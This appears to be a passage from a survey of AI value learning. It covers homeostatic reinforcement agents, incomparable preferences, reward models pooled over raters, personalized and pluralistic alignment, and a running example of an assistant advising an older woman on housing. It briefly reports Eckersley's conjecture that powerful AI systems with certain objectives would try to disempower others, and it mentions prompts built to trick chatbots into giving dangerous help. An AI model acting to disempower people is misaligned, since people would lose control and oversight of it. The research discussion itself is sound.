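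The reward an animal experiences also depends on what it expects an action to do. The model explains experiments in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water by mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin argue that animals estimate from taste how much food or drink will reduce their drive, and that calorie-free sweeteners are attractive because this estimate is too high.

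### A separate learner for each need

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, asked whether an agent with several set points learns better if it keeps the needs separate. Their simulated agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. Its four internal levels each had a set point of 5, started at 0.5 and fell slightly at every step, so the agent couldn't stay in one corner for long.

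One version of the agent used a single neural network and received a reward whenever its total drive fell. The other used four smaller networks with about the same total number of parameters as the single network. Each small network received a reward only for its own need and estimated how good each move would be for that need. The agent added the four estimates for each move and chose the move with the highest total.

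The version with four networks reached its set points sooner. It also needed almost no deliberate exploration, while the single network did well only after a period of random moves whose length the researchers had to tune. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each network's actions provide exploration for the others. When the agent follows the food network, the water network receives data from parts of the grid that its own actions would not have reached.

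Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, far above its set point. The agent with four networks kept the other three levels steady, but the agent with a single network lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

The formula for drive may explain part of that failure. The researchers set n to 4 and m to 2. Closing a gap of 1 then brings a reward of 1 if the other levels are at their set points, but only about 0.002 if another level is stuck 15 units too high and still counts towards the total. The single network may therefore have had almost no incentive to look after its remaining needs. A fairer comparison would give it a reward that adds up the four drives separately.

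The formula also implies that, for someone in constant severe pain, nothing except relief is worth much. This is doubtful, because many people in that position still value a visit from a friend.

A follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports the same advantages in a wider range of environments and finds that agents with separate learners coped well as the number of needs grew. The results are good evidence that keeping needs separate can help a machine learn, but they provide much less evidence about how to resolve conflicts between needs, because the agent in the first paper added up its estimates with equal weight. Dulberg and his co-authors suggest that a further learner could adjust the weights as circumstances change.

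### Language models with two targets

Language models can usually explain what a set point is, but acting on several of them over a long period is harder. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on four simple simulations, with ten runs of 100 steps for each. Both models mostly succeeded in the simulation that required keeping a single level near its target despite random fluctuations.

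When they had two independent levels to maintain, both models sometimes drove one level far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to the target of 100 for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until it was more than 220 above the target. In another run, it added larger and larger amounts, eventually more than 300 units at a time, and finished almost 11,000 above the target.

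A third simulation had two goals with no upper limit but diminishing returns, so the best strategy was to pursue both. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku at first divided ten units a step fairly evenly between the goals. From the eleventh step it gave all ten to the first goal, and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint to balance the goals improved performance but did not prevent such failures. In a run with the hint, GPT-4o mini finished with totals of 125 and 1,105.

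The fourth simulation involved harvesting a resource that grows back. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, and GPT-4o mini tended to take too little.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected these runs to illustrate kinds of failure and did not report overall failure rates. Both models are also small and old by current standards, so we can't estimate from these results how often today's assistants would fail. The runs do show that a short test can miss the problem. For example, an assistant that arranged visits for the older woman might look after her well for a month and then fill every day with company.

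The researchers offer one explanation based on training that rewards linear sums. If two goods add up, ten units of one are as good as five of each, so a model loses nothing by pursuing only one. They suggest training with diminishing returns or set points instead. Linear rewards could explain why the models dropped one of two unlimited goals, but they explain the runaway levels much less well, because overshooting a target lowers the total even in a linear sum.

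They also suggest that the models increasingly copied their own recent actions. This fits the runs in which a model repeated the same few numbers or raised them by equal steps. Researchers could easily test this by removing the record of earlier moves, which the models could see but did not need for the task, and checking whether the levels still rose out of control.

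## Choices between values with no common measure

Weights, thresholds and set points all imply that, of any two homes, one is better for the older woman or they are equally good. She may not see it that way. If the assistant asks whether she would rather keep her flat or move to her daughter's house, she might answer that she can't put either first, and give the same answer after months of thought. She could be in any of four situations, or several at once:

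- She has several values. She wants safety, company and self-direction, and none of them is just a means to another.
- She has no common scale for them. She couldn't say how much company would make up for an hour less of independence each day.
- She has no ranking. Neither home is better for her, and they aren't equally good.
- She doesn't know the ranking. One home is better for her, or they are equal, but she can't tell which.

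Chang (2013) observes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that philosophers have used "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". In the word's plainest sense, values are incommensurable if no common scale measures them all. If a person neither ranks two options nor considers them equally good, her preferences are incomplete.

### Several values, one ranking

Someone with several values can still rank every pair of options, either by using a weighted sum or by giving some values strict priority over others, which requires no exchange rate. Having only one value might still leave some pairs unranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of pleasures that differ in quality as well as quantity, as Mill thought they did.

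Regret is poor evidence of a gap because, as James Griffin pointed out, a person can be right to give up something irreplaceable. Someone who clearly prefers vanilla ice cream may still miss the chocolate, and the woman might miss her flat for years after a move that was plainly good for her.

Refusing to name a price is harder to interpret. The philosopher Joseph Raz considered someone who is indignant at being offered a large sum to leave his spouse for a month. Raz thought that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what qualifies a person to have companionship. He did not think companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. A learner that recorded the refusal as a very high price would therefore misinterpret it. Ruth Chang objects that, on this account, whether two things are incommensurable depends on which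 social conventions a person has joined.

### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument for gaps starts from a choice between two careers. Raz compared law with playing the clarinet, and Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, compares law with philosophy. Her version runs as follows:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The law career with an extra $1,000 is better than the same career without it.
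3. The law career with the extra $1,000 is still not better than the philosophy career.
4. If the original careers had been equally good, anything better than one would have been better than the other.
5. So the original careers were not equally good, and neither was better.

Most doubts concern the first and third steps. Careers are hard to compare, so one may be better even if we can't tell which. Chang answers this doubt with a simpler case. Someone tastes coffee and jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. She has all the relevant information and is the authority on what tastes better to her, so it is hard to see what she could be ignorant of.

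Chang also gives a version that doesn't rely on anyone's judgement of a particular pair. The law career becomes better than philosophy if its salary is raised enough, and worse if it is cut enough. If a single dollar can't turn a worse career into a better one, then at some salary in between, law must be neither better nor worse. It can't be exactly as good as philosophy at that salary either, because then 50 cents more would make it better and 50 cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would turn a worse career into a better one.

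Chang's argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one hair never makes a man bald, so no man is ever bald. She denies that it has the same flaw, but the resemblance is one reason some philosophers think such cases show only that the word "better" is vague.

### What the hard cases might be

Philosophers who accept that these choices are hard disagree about why.

| Reading | How the two options compare | What a chooser could do |
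|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but she can't tell which | Find out more |
| Incomparability | Nothing positive is true about how they compare | Take either, if it is enough that neither is worse |
| Parity | They compare in a fourth way, called being on a par | Take either and commit herself to it |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate whether one is better or they are equal | Accept that it may be indeterminate which choice is justified |

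Under Amartya Sen's standard, a justified choice need only be no worse than the alternatives, so someone can justifiably choose between incomparable options. A stricter standard requires the chosen option to be at least as good as every other, which is impossible when the options are incomparable. Chang also thinks a justified choice requires some positive comparison, which is partly why it matters to her whether options with no common measure are on a par or incomparable.

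Chang argues for parity by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and that would still be true if Mozart were slightly better. She then imagines a series of sculptors, from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks that so small a difference can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. If neither of them is better and they aren't equal, they must be on a par.

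Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that "comparable with" is vague, so the argument from the series of sculptors repeats the puzzle about baldness. If the phrase is precise, he says, the argument either assumes its conclusion or has no force against opponents.

John Broome has argued that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability, but his argument relies on a principle to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes a more modest claim, that the argument in its title can't distinguish incomparability from the indeterminacy that vague comparisons produce. This claim is enough for the vagueness reading to remain viable.

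An assistant mostly needs to know whether more information would help. Ignorance doesn't convincingly explain the tea and coffee case, but it could plausibly explain the woman's hesitation if she has never lived with her adult daughter. If she were still undecided after a long stay with her daughter, one of the other explanations would become more likely.

### A set of utility functions

Economists can describe preferences with gaps, where a person cannot rank two options, about as precisely as complete ones. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not assume people can compare every pair of options. *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) proved that if preferences satisfy the other standard axioms, a set of utility functions can represent them. A person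 considers A at least as good as B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility. She prefers A if, in addition, at least one function gives A a higher expected utility. If some functions give A a higher expected utility and others give B a higher one, she cannot rank the two.

Suppose two functions represent the older woman's preferences. One weights safety, company and self-direction at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the other at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

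| | Function favouring safety | Function favouring self-direction |
|---|---|---|
| Care home | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Her own flat | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Her daughter's house | 6.5 | 5.4 |

She prefers her daughter's house to the care home because it scores higher in both columns, so the assistant can stop suggesting the care home. Comparing the homes need by need could not rule it out. She has a gap between the flat and each of the other two homes.

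The example also reproduces the small-improvement argument. Handrails that raise the flat's safety score from 5 to 5.5 would raise its utilities to 5.75 and 7.1. She prefers the flat with handrails to the flat without, but she still has a gap between the flat with handrails and her daughter's house. The gap closes only when the flat's safety score reaches 7, where its first utility equals the house's 6.5.

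A value learner that is uncertain about someone's reward also uses several reward functions, but it assumes that one of them is right. If it gave these two equal probability, it would average them to get 6.25 for the flat and 5.95 for the daughter's house, and recommend the flat. Averaging is sensible if she has a ranking that the learner doesn't know yet, but if there is a gap in her preferences, it attributes to her a preference that she doesn't hold.

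The set of functions also settles a puzzle about risk that Caspar Hare raised. In one gamble, heads gives her the flat with handrails and tails gives her her daughter's house with a small improvement. In the other, heads gives her the ordinary house and tails gives her the ordinary flat. However the coin lands, she can't rank the two gambles' outcomes against each other. Yet the first gamble offers the same chance of each home, slightly improved. Both functions give it a higher expected utility, so she prefers it.

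Gaps can also help when an assistant's principles contradict one another. Suppose it ranks the daughter's house above the flat for safety, the flat above the care home for independence, and the care home above the daughter's house because the daughter would have to give up her job. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) proves that the assistant can't repair such a circle by leaving just one comparison open and has to leave at least two. If it left open only the comparison between the care home and the daughter's house, the other two would still put the daughter's house above the care home.

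### Trading down step by step

Many decision theorists think a rational person's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Gustafsson (2022) defends this view in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the person who makes it, that is certain to leave her worse off. He considers the money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence compelling, but for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump.

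Suppose the woman lives in the flat with handrails. She agrees to swap it for her daughter's house, since neither is worse. Later she agrees to swap the house for an otherwise identical flat without handrails, since neither is worse there either. She then pays $500 to have handrails fitted and is back where she started, with $500 less.

Her preferences allow these swaps but don't require them. A person with circular preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, wants to make each trade, whereas the woman could decline the second one. A defender of completeness may reply that she shouldn't put herself in a position where her preferences would permit such a loss. But that is a demanding form of caution if she can see the bad trade coming and turn it down.

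Several philosophers have explained why someone who chose law over music might later turn down a lesser career in music. Nien-hê Hsieh argues that choosing a career can deepen a person's appreciation of it, so that the reasons for the alternative no longer apply to her in the same way. Chang thinks that when the reasons a person finds don't settle the choice, she can create a new one by committing to an option. Broome suggests that someone who chooses law over music has also decided against every lesser career in music. She may change her mind, but she then has to disown her earlier choice, and it would be puzzling if she endorsed both decisions at once.

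Under a simple rule that captures much of this, a person never accepts an option worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up the flat with handrails, the woman would refuse the flat without them. She could still go back to the flat with handrails, or take something better, so her first choice limits her later ones without fully settling her preferences.

### What forced answers hide

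Much of the data for preference learning comes from people who have to pick one of two options. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) examined transcripts of interviews in which 20 people each compared potential kidney recipients three times. Eighteen showed signs of indecision, such as hedging or arguing back and forth, at least once. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

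Suppose the older woman has to choose between homes many times. She picks the flat over her daughter's house half the time, and adding handrails doesn't change that. She does choose the flat with handrails over the flat without 88% of the time. A learner that fits one reward to each home, using equal numbers of answers to each question, would arrive at these predictions:

| Choice | Her answers | Fitted model |
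|---|---|---|
| Flat over daughter's house | 50% | 37% |
| Flat with handrails over daughter's house | 50% | 63% |
| Flat with handrails over flat without | 88% | 75% |

All three predictions are wrong, and more answers wouldn't help. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that this kind of training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the data, whether or not the data came from such a model. The assistant would conclude that handrails make the flat the better home.

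Her answers may also look like mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a person with two utility functions as resolving a forced choice by weighting them, with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. With the functions in the earlier table, the woman picks the flat over her daughter's house whenever the function favouring safety gets less than about 62% of the weight. If that weight averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, she picks the flat about three times in four. But she picks her daughter's house over the care home every time, because both functions rank it higher.

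A person may choose consistently when her values agree and waver only when they conflict. Benavoli and his co-authors show that a robot would still conclude that she makes errors. In their model, a robot that is certain what she wants and thinks she makes errors never leaves a decision to her. If she is rational and can report that options are incomparable, deferring to her is never worse than acting alone on all her utility functions together. This does not show that the robot should defer, because it may find deferring and acting alone incomparable too.

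Flanigan and Si measured what is lost when people are forced to choose. In their model, a person adds up the weighted evidence for each option. She is indifferent if the combined total is small, and conflicted if it is large but the two sides nearly balance. If the woman's three needs have equal weight and their scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the daughter's house has an advantage of 0.23 in safety and company, and the flat has an advantage of 0.17 in self-direction. The total is 0.40 and the difference is 0.07, so with both of the model's thresholds at 0.25 she is conflicted. If she were choosing between two rooms in the care home that differed by one point of company, the total would be 0.03 and she would be indifferent.

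The researchers simulated people with five priorities, using 40 random sets of weights. The learner assumed ordinary noisy choice, but undecided people answered in one of three other ways. The table shows how much the learner's later decisions lost, as a share of what was at stake.

| How undecided people answered | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| By tossing a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
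| By their most important decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| By picking whoever was most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, so forced answers may be good enough for many routine decisions. But the learner's estimates of the weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, which matters to anyone using them to describe what a person cares about.

Letting the simulated people report indecision also made learning faster. With moderate amounts of indecision, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014, out of a maximum of 2. The error was 0.16 when people gave forced answers that fitted the learner's assumptions perfectly, and 0.34 when the learner discarded undecided answers. An undecided answer is informative because it implies that the two sides nearly balance or that little is at stake, whereas a decisive answer mostly reveals which side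 is stronger. Distinguishing conflict from indifference made little difference. However, the simulated people reported their indecision accurately, and real people might say "I can't decide" to avoid the effort of choosing.

Christiano and his co-authors left out such answers when they trained their reward model. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) instead let a person label each pair as better, worse, equal or incomparable, and they learn several rewards at once. In their model, the incomparable label becomes more likely as the differences in reward vary more across objectives. With one choice of settings (γ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0) and the woman's two utility functions as the objectives, the model gives a 63% chance that she calls the flat and her daughter's house incomparable. For her daughter's house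 and the care home, that chance is 31%, and her most likely answer, at 41%, is that she prefers the house.

This method has three drawbacks. Drago and colleagues prove that every model with the properties they want has a training problem in which a program may settle on a poor solution. Someone also has to tell the learner how many objectives there are. Finally, the method produces a set of undominated behaviours, and a person or some further rule still has to choose among them.

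Sometimes a person hesitates because the question leaves out what her answer depends on. Suppose the woman wants to divide her weekends about equally between her family and herself, with slightly more for her family. If the assistant asks about each weekend separately, she may choose her family every time, and the assistant will fill every weekend with visits. Flanigan and Si construct a case like this in which the learner fits every answer exactly and still recommends nearly the worst possible rule. The assistant could avoid this mistake by asking about the whole month, but not by adding a "can't decide" button.

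### Telling a gap from a tie

The assistant can use small improvements to test whether the woman values the two homes equally or has a gap in her preferences. It first checks that she prefers the flat with handrails to the flat without, and her daughter's house with a private sitting room to the house without. It then asks her to compare the improved flat with the ordinary house, and the improved house with the ordinary flat. If she values the original homes equally, she should choose the improved home both times. If she can't choose in either comparison, she probably has a gap.

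The assistant needs both comparisons, because she might have a single scale but be unable to notice small differences on it. Suppose she can't distinguish homes whose scores differ by less than 1. The flat scores 5.4, her daughter's house scores 6, and each improvement adds 1.2, which she can notice. The improved flat scores 6.6, too close to the ordinary house for her to choose between them, so that comparison alone would suggest a gap. But the improved house scores 7.2, and she would choose it over the ordinary flat. The two differences, 0.6 and 1.8, add up to the two improvements, 2.4 in total, so on a single scale at least one of the differences must be big enough to notice.

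A learner that has data only on forced choices could look for the same pattern in how often she picks each home. It would need many answers, and she may remember her last answer and repeat it.

Ignorance can produce the same test result. If she has no idea how she would like living with her daughter, a private sitting room may not help her decide. The assistant could arrange a stay and then ask again. The test can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness, but the assistant seldom needs to, since neither would give it a reason to recommend one home over the other.

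### When neither home comes first

Eckersley thinks a person who can't choose is sometimes "torn" between objectives that nobody can trade off, and that designers wrongly treat her answer as a tie or as no information. He lists what a system could do with options it can't rank: do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, search for something clearly better, treat the options as equally good, or do research that might break the tie. He considers none of these ideal, and some are much worse than others for the older woman.

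Treating the homes as equally good would let something trivial, such as a slightly lower electricity bill, decide where she lives. Doing nothing leaves her in the flat, so it isn't neutral either. Tossing a coin would be fine for choosing tonight's film, but for a home it would take away a decision that Raz and Chang regard as an opportunity for a person to exercise her will.

Searching for another option is often worth trying first. A flat near her daughter's that scored 6 for safety, 7 for company and 9 for self-direction would have utilities of 7.0 and 8.0, so she would prefer it to both homes. If there is no such flat, the assistant can drop the care home, describe what she would gain and lose in each of the other two, and help her keep her current flat while she tries living with her daughter. Once she has chosen, it should remember what she turned down so that it doesn't later offer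 her something worse. It should not record that she ranks the home she chose above the other one.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful AI systems whose objectives are open-ended and certain would almost always try to disempower others, while systems with uncertain objectives would not, unless the others threatened a wide range of those objectives. He proves neither conjecture. Gaps may make an assistant defer where its utility functions disagree, but they give it no reason to defer where the functions agree. An assistant with the two functions in the table would be as sure as one with a single function that the woman should choose her daughter's house over the care home, and it would be just as wrong if both functions left out something she cared about.

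## One learned model for people with different priorities

Developers usually train one reward model on comparisons from many raters and leave out who gave which answer. The pooled answers of many people with firm but different preferences can then look exactly like the answers of one undecided person. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input. The rater's identity is the main example, but the rater's instructions or even the day of the week would also count.

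Suppose a developer asks 100 older people, several times each, whether they would rather live in a care home or in their own flat. Sixty put safety first and always choose the care home. Forty put self-direction first and always choose the flat. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these answers gives the care home a 60% chance of being chosen, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if all 100 people were mildly unsure and each chose the care home six times in ten.

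An assistant that maximises this reward recommends the care home to everyone in both cases. This does little harm if everyone is mildly unsure, but if the population is split, forty people get advice they would refuse every time. More anonymous answers won't distinguish the two cases, but two answers from each named person would be enough. In the split population a person's two answers always match, whereas an unsure person's answers match only 52% of the time.

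### Preference learning as an election

With more than two options, a pooled reward model behaves like a voting rule that nobody chose. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks options by their Borda count, which gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. This is the same as ranking options by the average share of comparisons they win. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the model can give any option any score.

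Suppose the 60 people value each home by its safety score, the 40 value it by its self-direction score, and the two scales are comparable.

| Home | Value to the 60 | Value to the 40 | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care home | 9 | 2 | 6.2 | 60% |
| Daughter's house | 7 | 4 | 5.8 | 50% |
| Own flat | 5 | 9 | 6.6 | 40% |

The learned reward puts the care home first and the flat last, but the flat has the highest average value. Moving from the care home to the flat lowers the value by four points for each of the 60 people and raises it by seven for each of the 40. A comparison records which home someone prefers, but not how much.

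Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Training on users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly better for most users and much worse for the few who can't afford college without the grant.

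No algorithm can always recover average values from anonymous comparisons. Suppose half the people in one town would gain 3 points from moving house and half would lose 1, an average gain of 1 point. In another town, half would gain 1 and half would lose 3, an average loss of 1 point. Both towns produce the same data, a 50-50 split, so any algorithm has to give the same answer for both.

Pooling is harmless in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if people's departures from the average are random and follow the same distribution for every option, the learned ranking will normally match the ranking by average value. They add that ignoring how strongly people feel can be an advantage, because catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

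Borda count also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the developer adds a room in a neighbour's house. Everyone likes it a little less than the daughter's house, but the 60 still prefer it to the flat and the 40 still prefer it to the care home. The daughter's house now wins 67% of its comparisons and the care home 60%, so the assistant recommends the daughter's house to everyone. That may be a reasonable compromise, as it is everyone's second choice, but the assistant recommends it only because the developer added a room that is nobody's first choice.

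The 60 people could make the care home win again by pretending to prefer the neighbour's room to the daughter's house. Raters who understand how a developer will use their answers therefore have a reason to lie, which is a well-known weakness of Borda count.

### Scores with a spread

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose keeps the answers anonymous but has the model learn a distribution of scores for each option. In one version, option A has a mean score μ(A) and a standard deviation σ(A), and

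P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A wide spread indicates that something missing from the data, such as who was answering, has a large effect on the option's score. A second version of the model drops the bell curve and assigns a probability to each of ten possible scores.

They tested the method on comparisons of chatbot replies. Half the labels marked the more helpful reply and half the less harmful one, and the model had no information about which labels were which. They then collected 187 pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful reply higher, and how often it agreed with people about which of two ordinary replies was more helpful.

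| Reward model | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, ten scores, compared by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Trained on both, ten scores, compared by lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The first two rows show a clear trade-off between helpfulness and safety, since the safest model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Comparing replies by the bottom of their score range roughly halved the single-score model's failures but lowered agreement on helpfulness by two percentage points.

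This kind of caution works well for dangerous replies, but it would be a poor way to choose homes. The assistant would learn from a wide spread that people disagree about the care home, but not which people like it. The same spread could also come from individuals who are torn. An assistant that always avoided the lowest score would recommend the flat to all 100 people, including the 60 who want to leave it.

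### A model for each person

If the developer knows which answers came from the same person, a model can learn a separate reward for each person. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) does this with two neural networks. The first turns a few of a person's comparisons between options into a short list of numbers, called a latent variable, and a measure of how uncertain those numbers are. The second takes those numbers and an option, and outputs that person's reward for the option.

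Training adjusts both networks to predict the person's other comparisons. It also penalises summaries that stray far from a shared bell-shaped distribution, which discourages the networks from memorising individuals. Nobody has to define the groups in advance. A new user answers two to eight questions, and the system can select the most informative ones for her. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way achieved the same performance with half as many questions.

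Poddar and colleagues also tested the method on chatbot replies with two types of simulated user, one who preferred the more helpful reply and one who preferred the more honest one. They kept only the questions on which the two types disagreed. A pooled model predicted 49.8% of choices correctly, no better than chance, while the personal model predicted 74.8%. When they added types that cared about following instructions and about truthfulness, the pooled model's accuracy rose to 53.5% and the personal model's fell to 61.5%.

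The personal summary can also stop working without anyone noticing. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, repeated the test with newer language models and their own version of the data. With four types of user, the first network gave everyone the same summary in every setting they tried. With the smaller of the two language models, the personal model was right 57.0% of the time and the pooled model 57.1%. The second network could already predict fairly well from the replies alone, and the penalty is smallest when all the summaries are the same.

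Their solution is to reverse all of a person's answers, creating an imaginary user with the opposite tastes, and to train the first network to give that user the opposite summary. This raised accuracy to 61.6% with four types but added only about one percentage point with two. The improvement is real but small, since guessing scores 50% on this task. A developer who sells personal advice should at least run Kim and Kim's check, which replaces a user's summary with random numbers. If the predictions are just as good afterwards, the product is using one reward model for everybody.

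### When everyone has to share one answer

Personal models can't settle a decision that many people share. A council with money for one building has to choose between a care home and a block of flats, however well it knows each resident's priorities.

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024, protects whichever group would do worst. It assumes that the raters fall into a few groups, each with its own reward function. It estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each group, refits the rewards, and repeats until the estimates settle. It then trains the system to maximise the lowest expected reward of any group. In the table of homes, the worst-off group gets 2 from the care home, 4 from the daughter's house and 5 from the flat, so this rule selects the flat.

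The rule ignores the size of the groups, so it would still select the flat if 99 people put safety first and one put self-direction first. It can also let one person decide for everyone. Suppose a resident needs constant nursing and gets 3 from the care home and 1 from anything else. If she counts as her own group, the rule switches to the care home. Protecting the worst-off is most convincing when one group faces serious harm and the others face inconvenience, but the developer needs scores that are comparable between people to tell whether this is the case.

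Another approach is to choose a voting rule openly. Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, to handle diverse feedback. Copeland's rule, for example, ranks each option by how many others it beats in a one-on-one majority vote. It puts the care home first whether or not the neighbour's room is on the list.

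The available data restrict which voting rules a developer can use. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled shares of wins are enough for Borda count and Copeland's rule but not for a vote based on first choices. Suppose one person ranks the care home first, then the daughter's house, then the flat, and a second person ranks them in reverse. Every comparison is tied, and would still be tied if both people swapped the care home and the daughter's house in their rankings. But the swap would change the first choices from the care home and the flat to the daughter's house and the flat. A developer who wants to count first choices therefore has to collect whole rankings.

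### Three aims that need different tests

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a system could respond to disagreement. Suppose someone asks whether an older person should move into a care home after a fall.

- **Overton pluralism** means presenting the range of reasonable answers, such as moving, staying put with an alarm, or living with family.
- **Steerable pluralism** means following a chosen view. If the user says that independence matters most, the answer should reflect that.
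- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a particular population does.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, explain why success at one of these aims is poor evidence of success at another. For the first aim, a system should include most of the views people hold without inventing others. For the second, its answers should move towards what people with a given priority have been found to want, because an answer can change a great deal and still caricature those people.

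The third aim requires comparing the model's predictions with real frequencies, and a good overall match can hide serious errors. Suppose two groups of equal size choose the care home 80% and 20% of the time. A model that swaps the groups still predicts the correct overall figure of 50%. Or suppose 70% of people give one answer, 20% a second and 10% a third, while a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The model misplaces only a tenth of the answers, but it leaves out a view that one person in ten holds.

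Matching a distribution is a sensible aim for a program that simulates a survey, but a bad one for an adviser. If the assistant recommended the care home to a random 60 of the 100 people and the flat to the other 40, about 52 would get the recommendation they wanted. Recommending the care home to everyone would suit 60, and correctly steering each recommendation to the person's priority would suit all 100.

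Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work available up to 14 October 2026 and found 70 relevant papers and datasets. Only 29 specified both an aim and the real people whose answers would define success. Some covered more than one combination of aim and population, which made 38 combinations in all. Of these, 18 concerned matching a distribution, 16 concerned steering, and only four concerned showing a range of views. None of those four examined which views are reasonable within a particular country or social group.

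### Steering towards a group

Much of the recent work is on steering models towards the values of a country or a political party. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found that this may not require new human answers. In their method, a language model predicts how a group would answer a set of questions. A search then changes the answers until each one is as predictable as possible from the others, and the final set goes into the prompt as examples.

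These examples worked about as well as real human answers. With them, a model predicted the most common answer in a country 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% with real answers. The figures were 81.9% and 81.0% for American party supporters, and 78.7% and 79.2% for users with four different conversational styles. When Mahbub and colleagues tried examples that were just as accurate but less consistent with one another, the model scored about eight points lower on the two opinion surveys.

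The importance of consistency is also a reason for caution. In the two survey tests, the correct answer is the group's most common one, so a method isn't penalised for making a group's opinions look neater than they are. People often hold combinations of views that their neighbours would find odd. The method gave no significant improvement for political independents, perhaps because their views are harder to predict from one another. It also didn't help for Nigeria or Russia, and the results for Brazil got worse. For groups that the model has little information about, asking people the questions where its predictions were least certain helped more than asking the same number of arbitrary questions.

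*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) instead started from real people's answers to a large international survey of values. It used 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and kept the questions about how people ought to live or act. Language models then turned each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that the person would probably favour and one that they would not. The resulting dataset contains about 500,000 comparisons.

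The researchers trained one version of a small language model for each of five countries and compared each version's values with those from a separate survey of middle managers. Training reduced the error by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. Telling the original model the user's country reduced it by at most 6.3%. People in India and Japan judged the trained model's replies more typical of their country about 70% of the time. In Brazil the figure was 58%, which could be due to chance. The researchers had selected the prompts on which the trained and original models differed most, so people would probably notice less difference in ordinary use.

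The five trained models were still far too similar, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles, compared with 30% under another training method. Much of the improvement may therefore come from all five models shifting in the same way away from the original model's values. Learning what distinguishes India from Japan is harder, and the results still seem to be averaged across countries even though the developers trained a separate model for each one.

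Matching people's cultural values can also conflict with safety. If a survey respondent said that bribery can be justified, or that men have more right to a job than women, the dataset contains replies that defend those views. On equality between men and women, training on the dataset hardly moved the models towards the countries' profiles. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier safety training may have limited the change. If so, the safety training did some good, because a higher score for cultural accuracy would have meant worse advice for women.

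### Stereotypes and flattery

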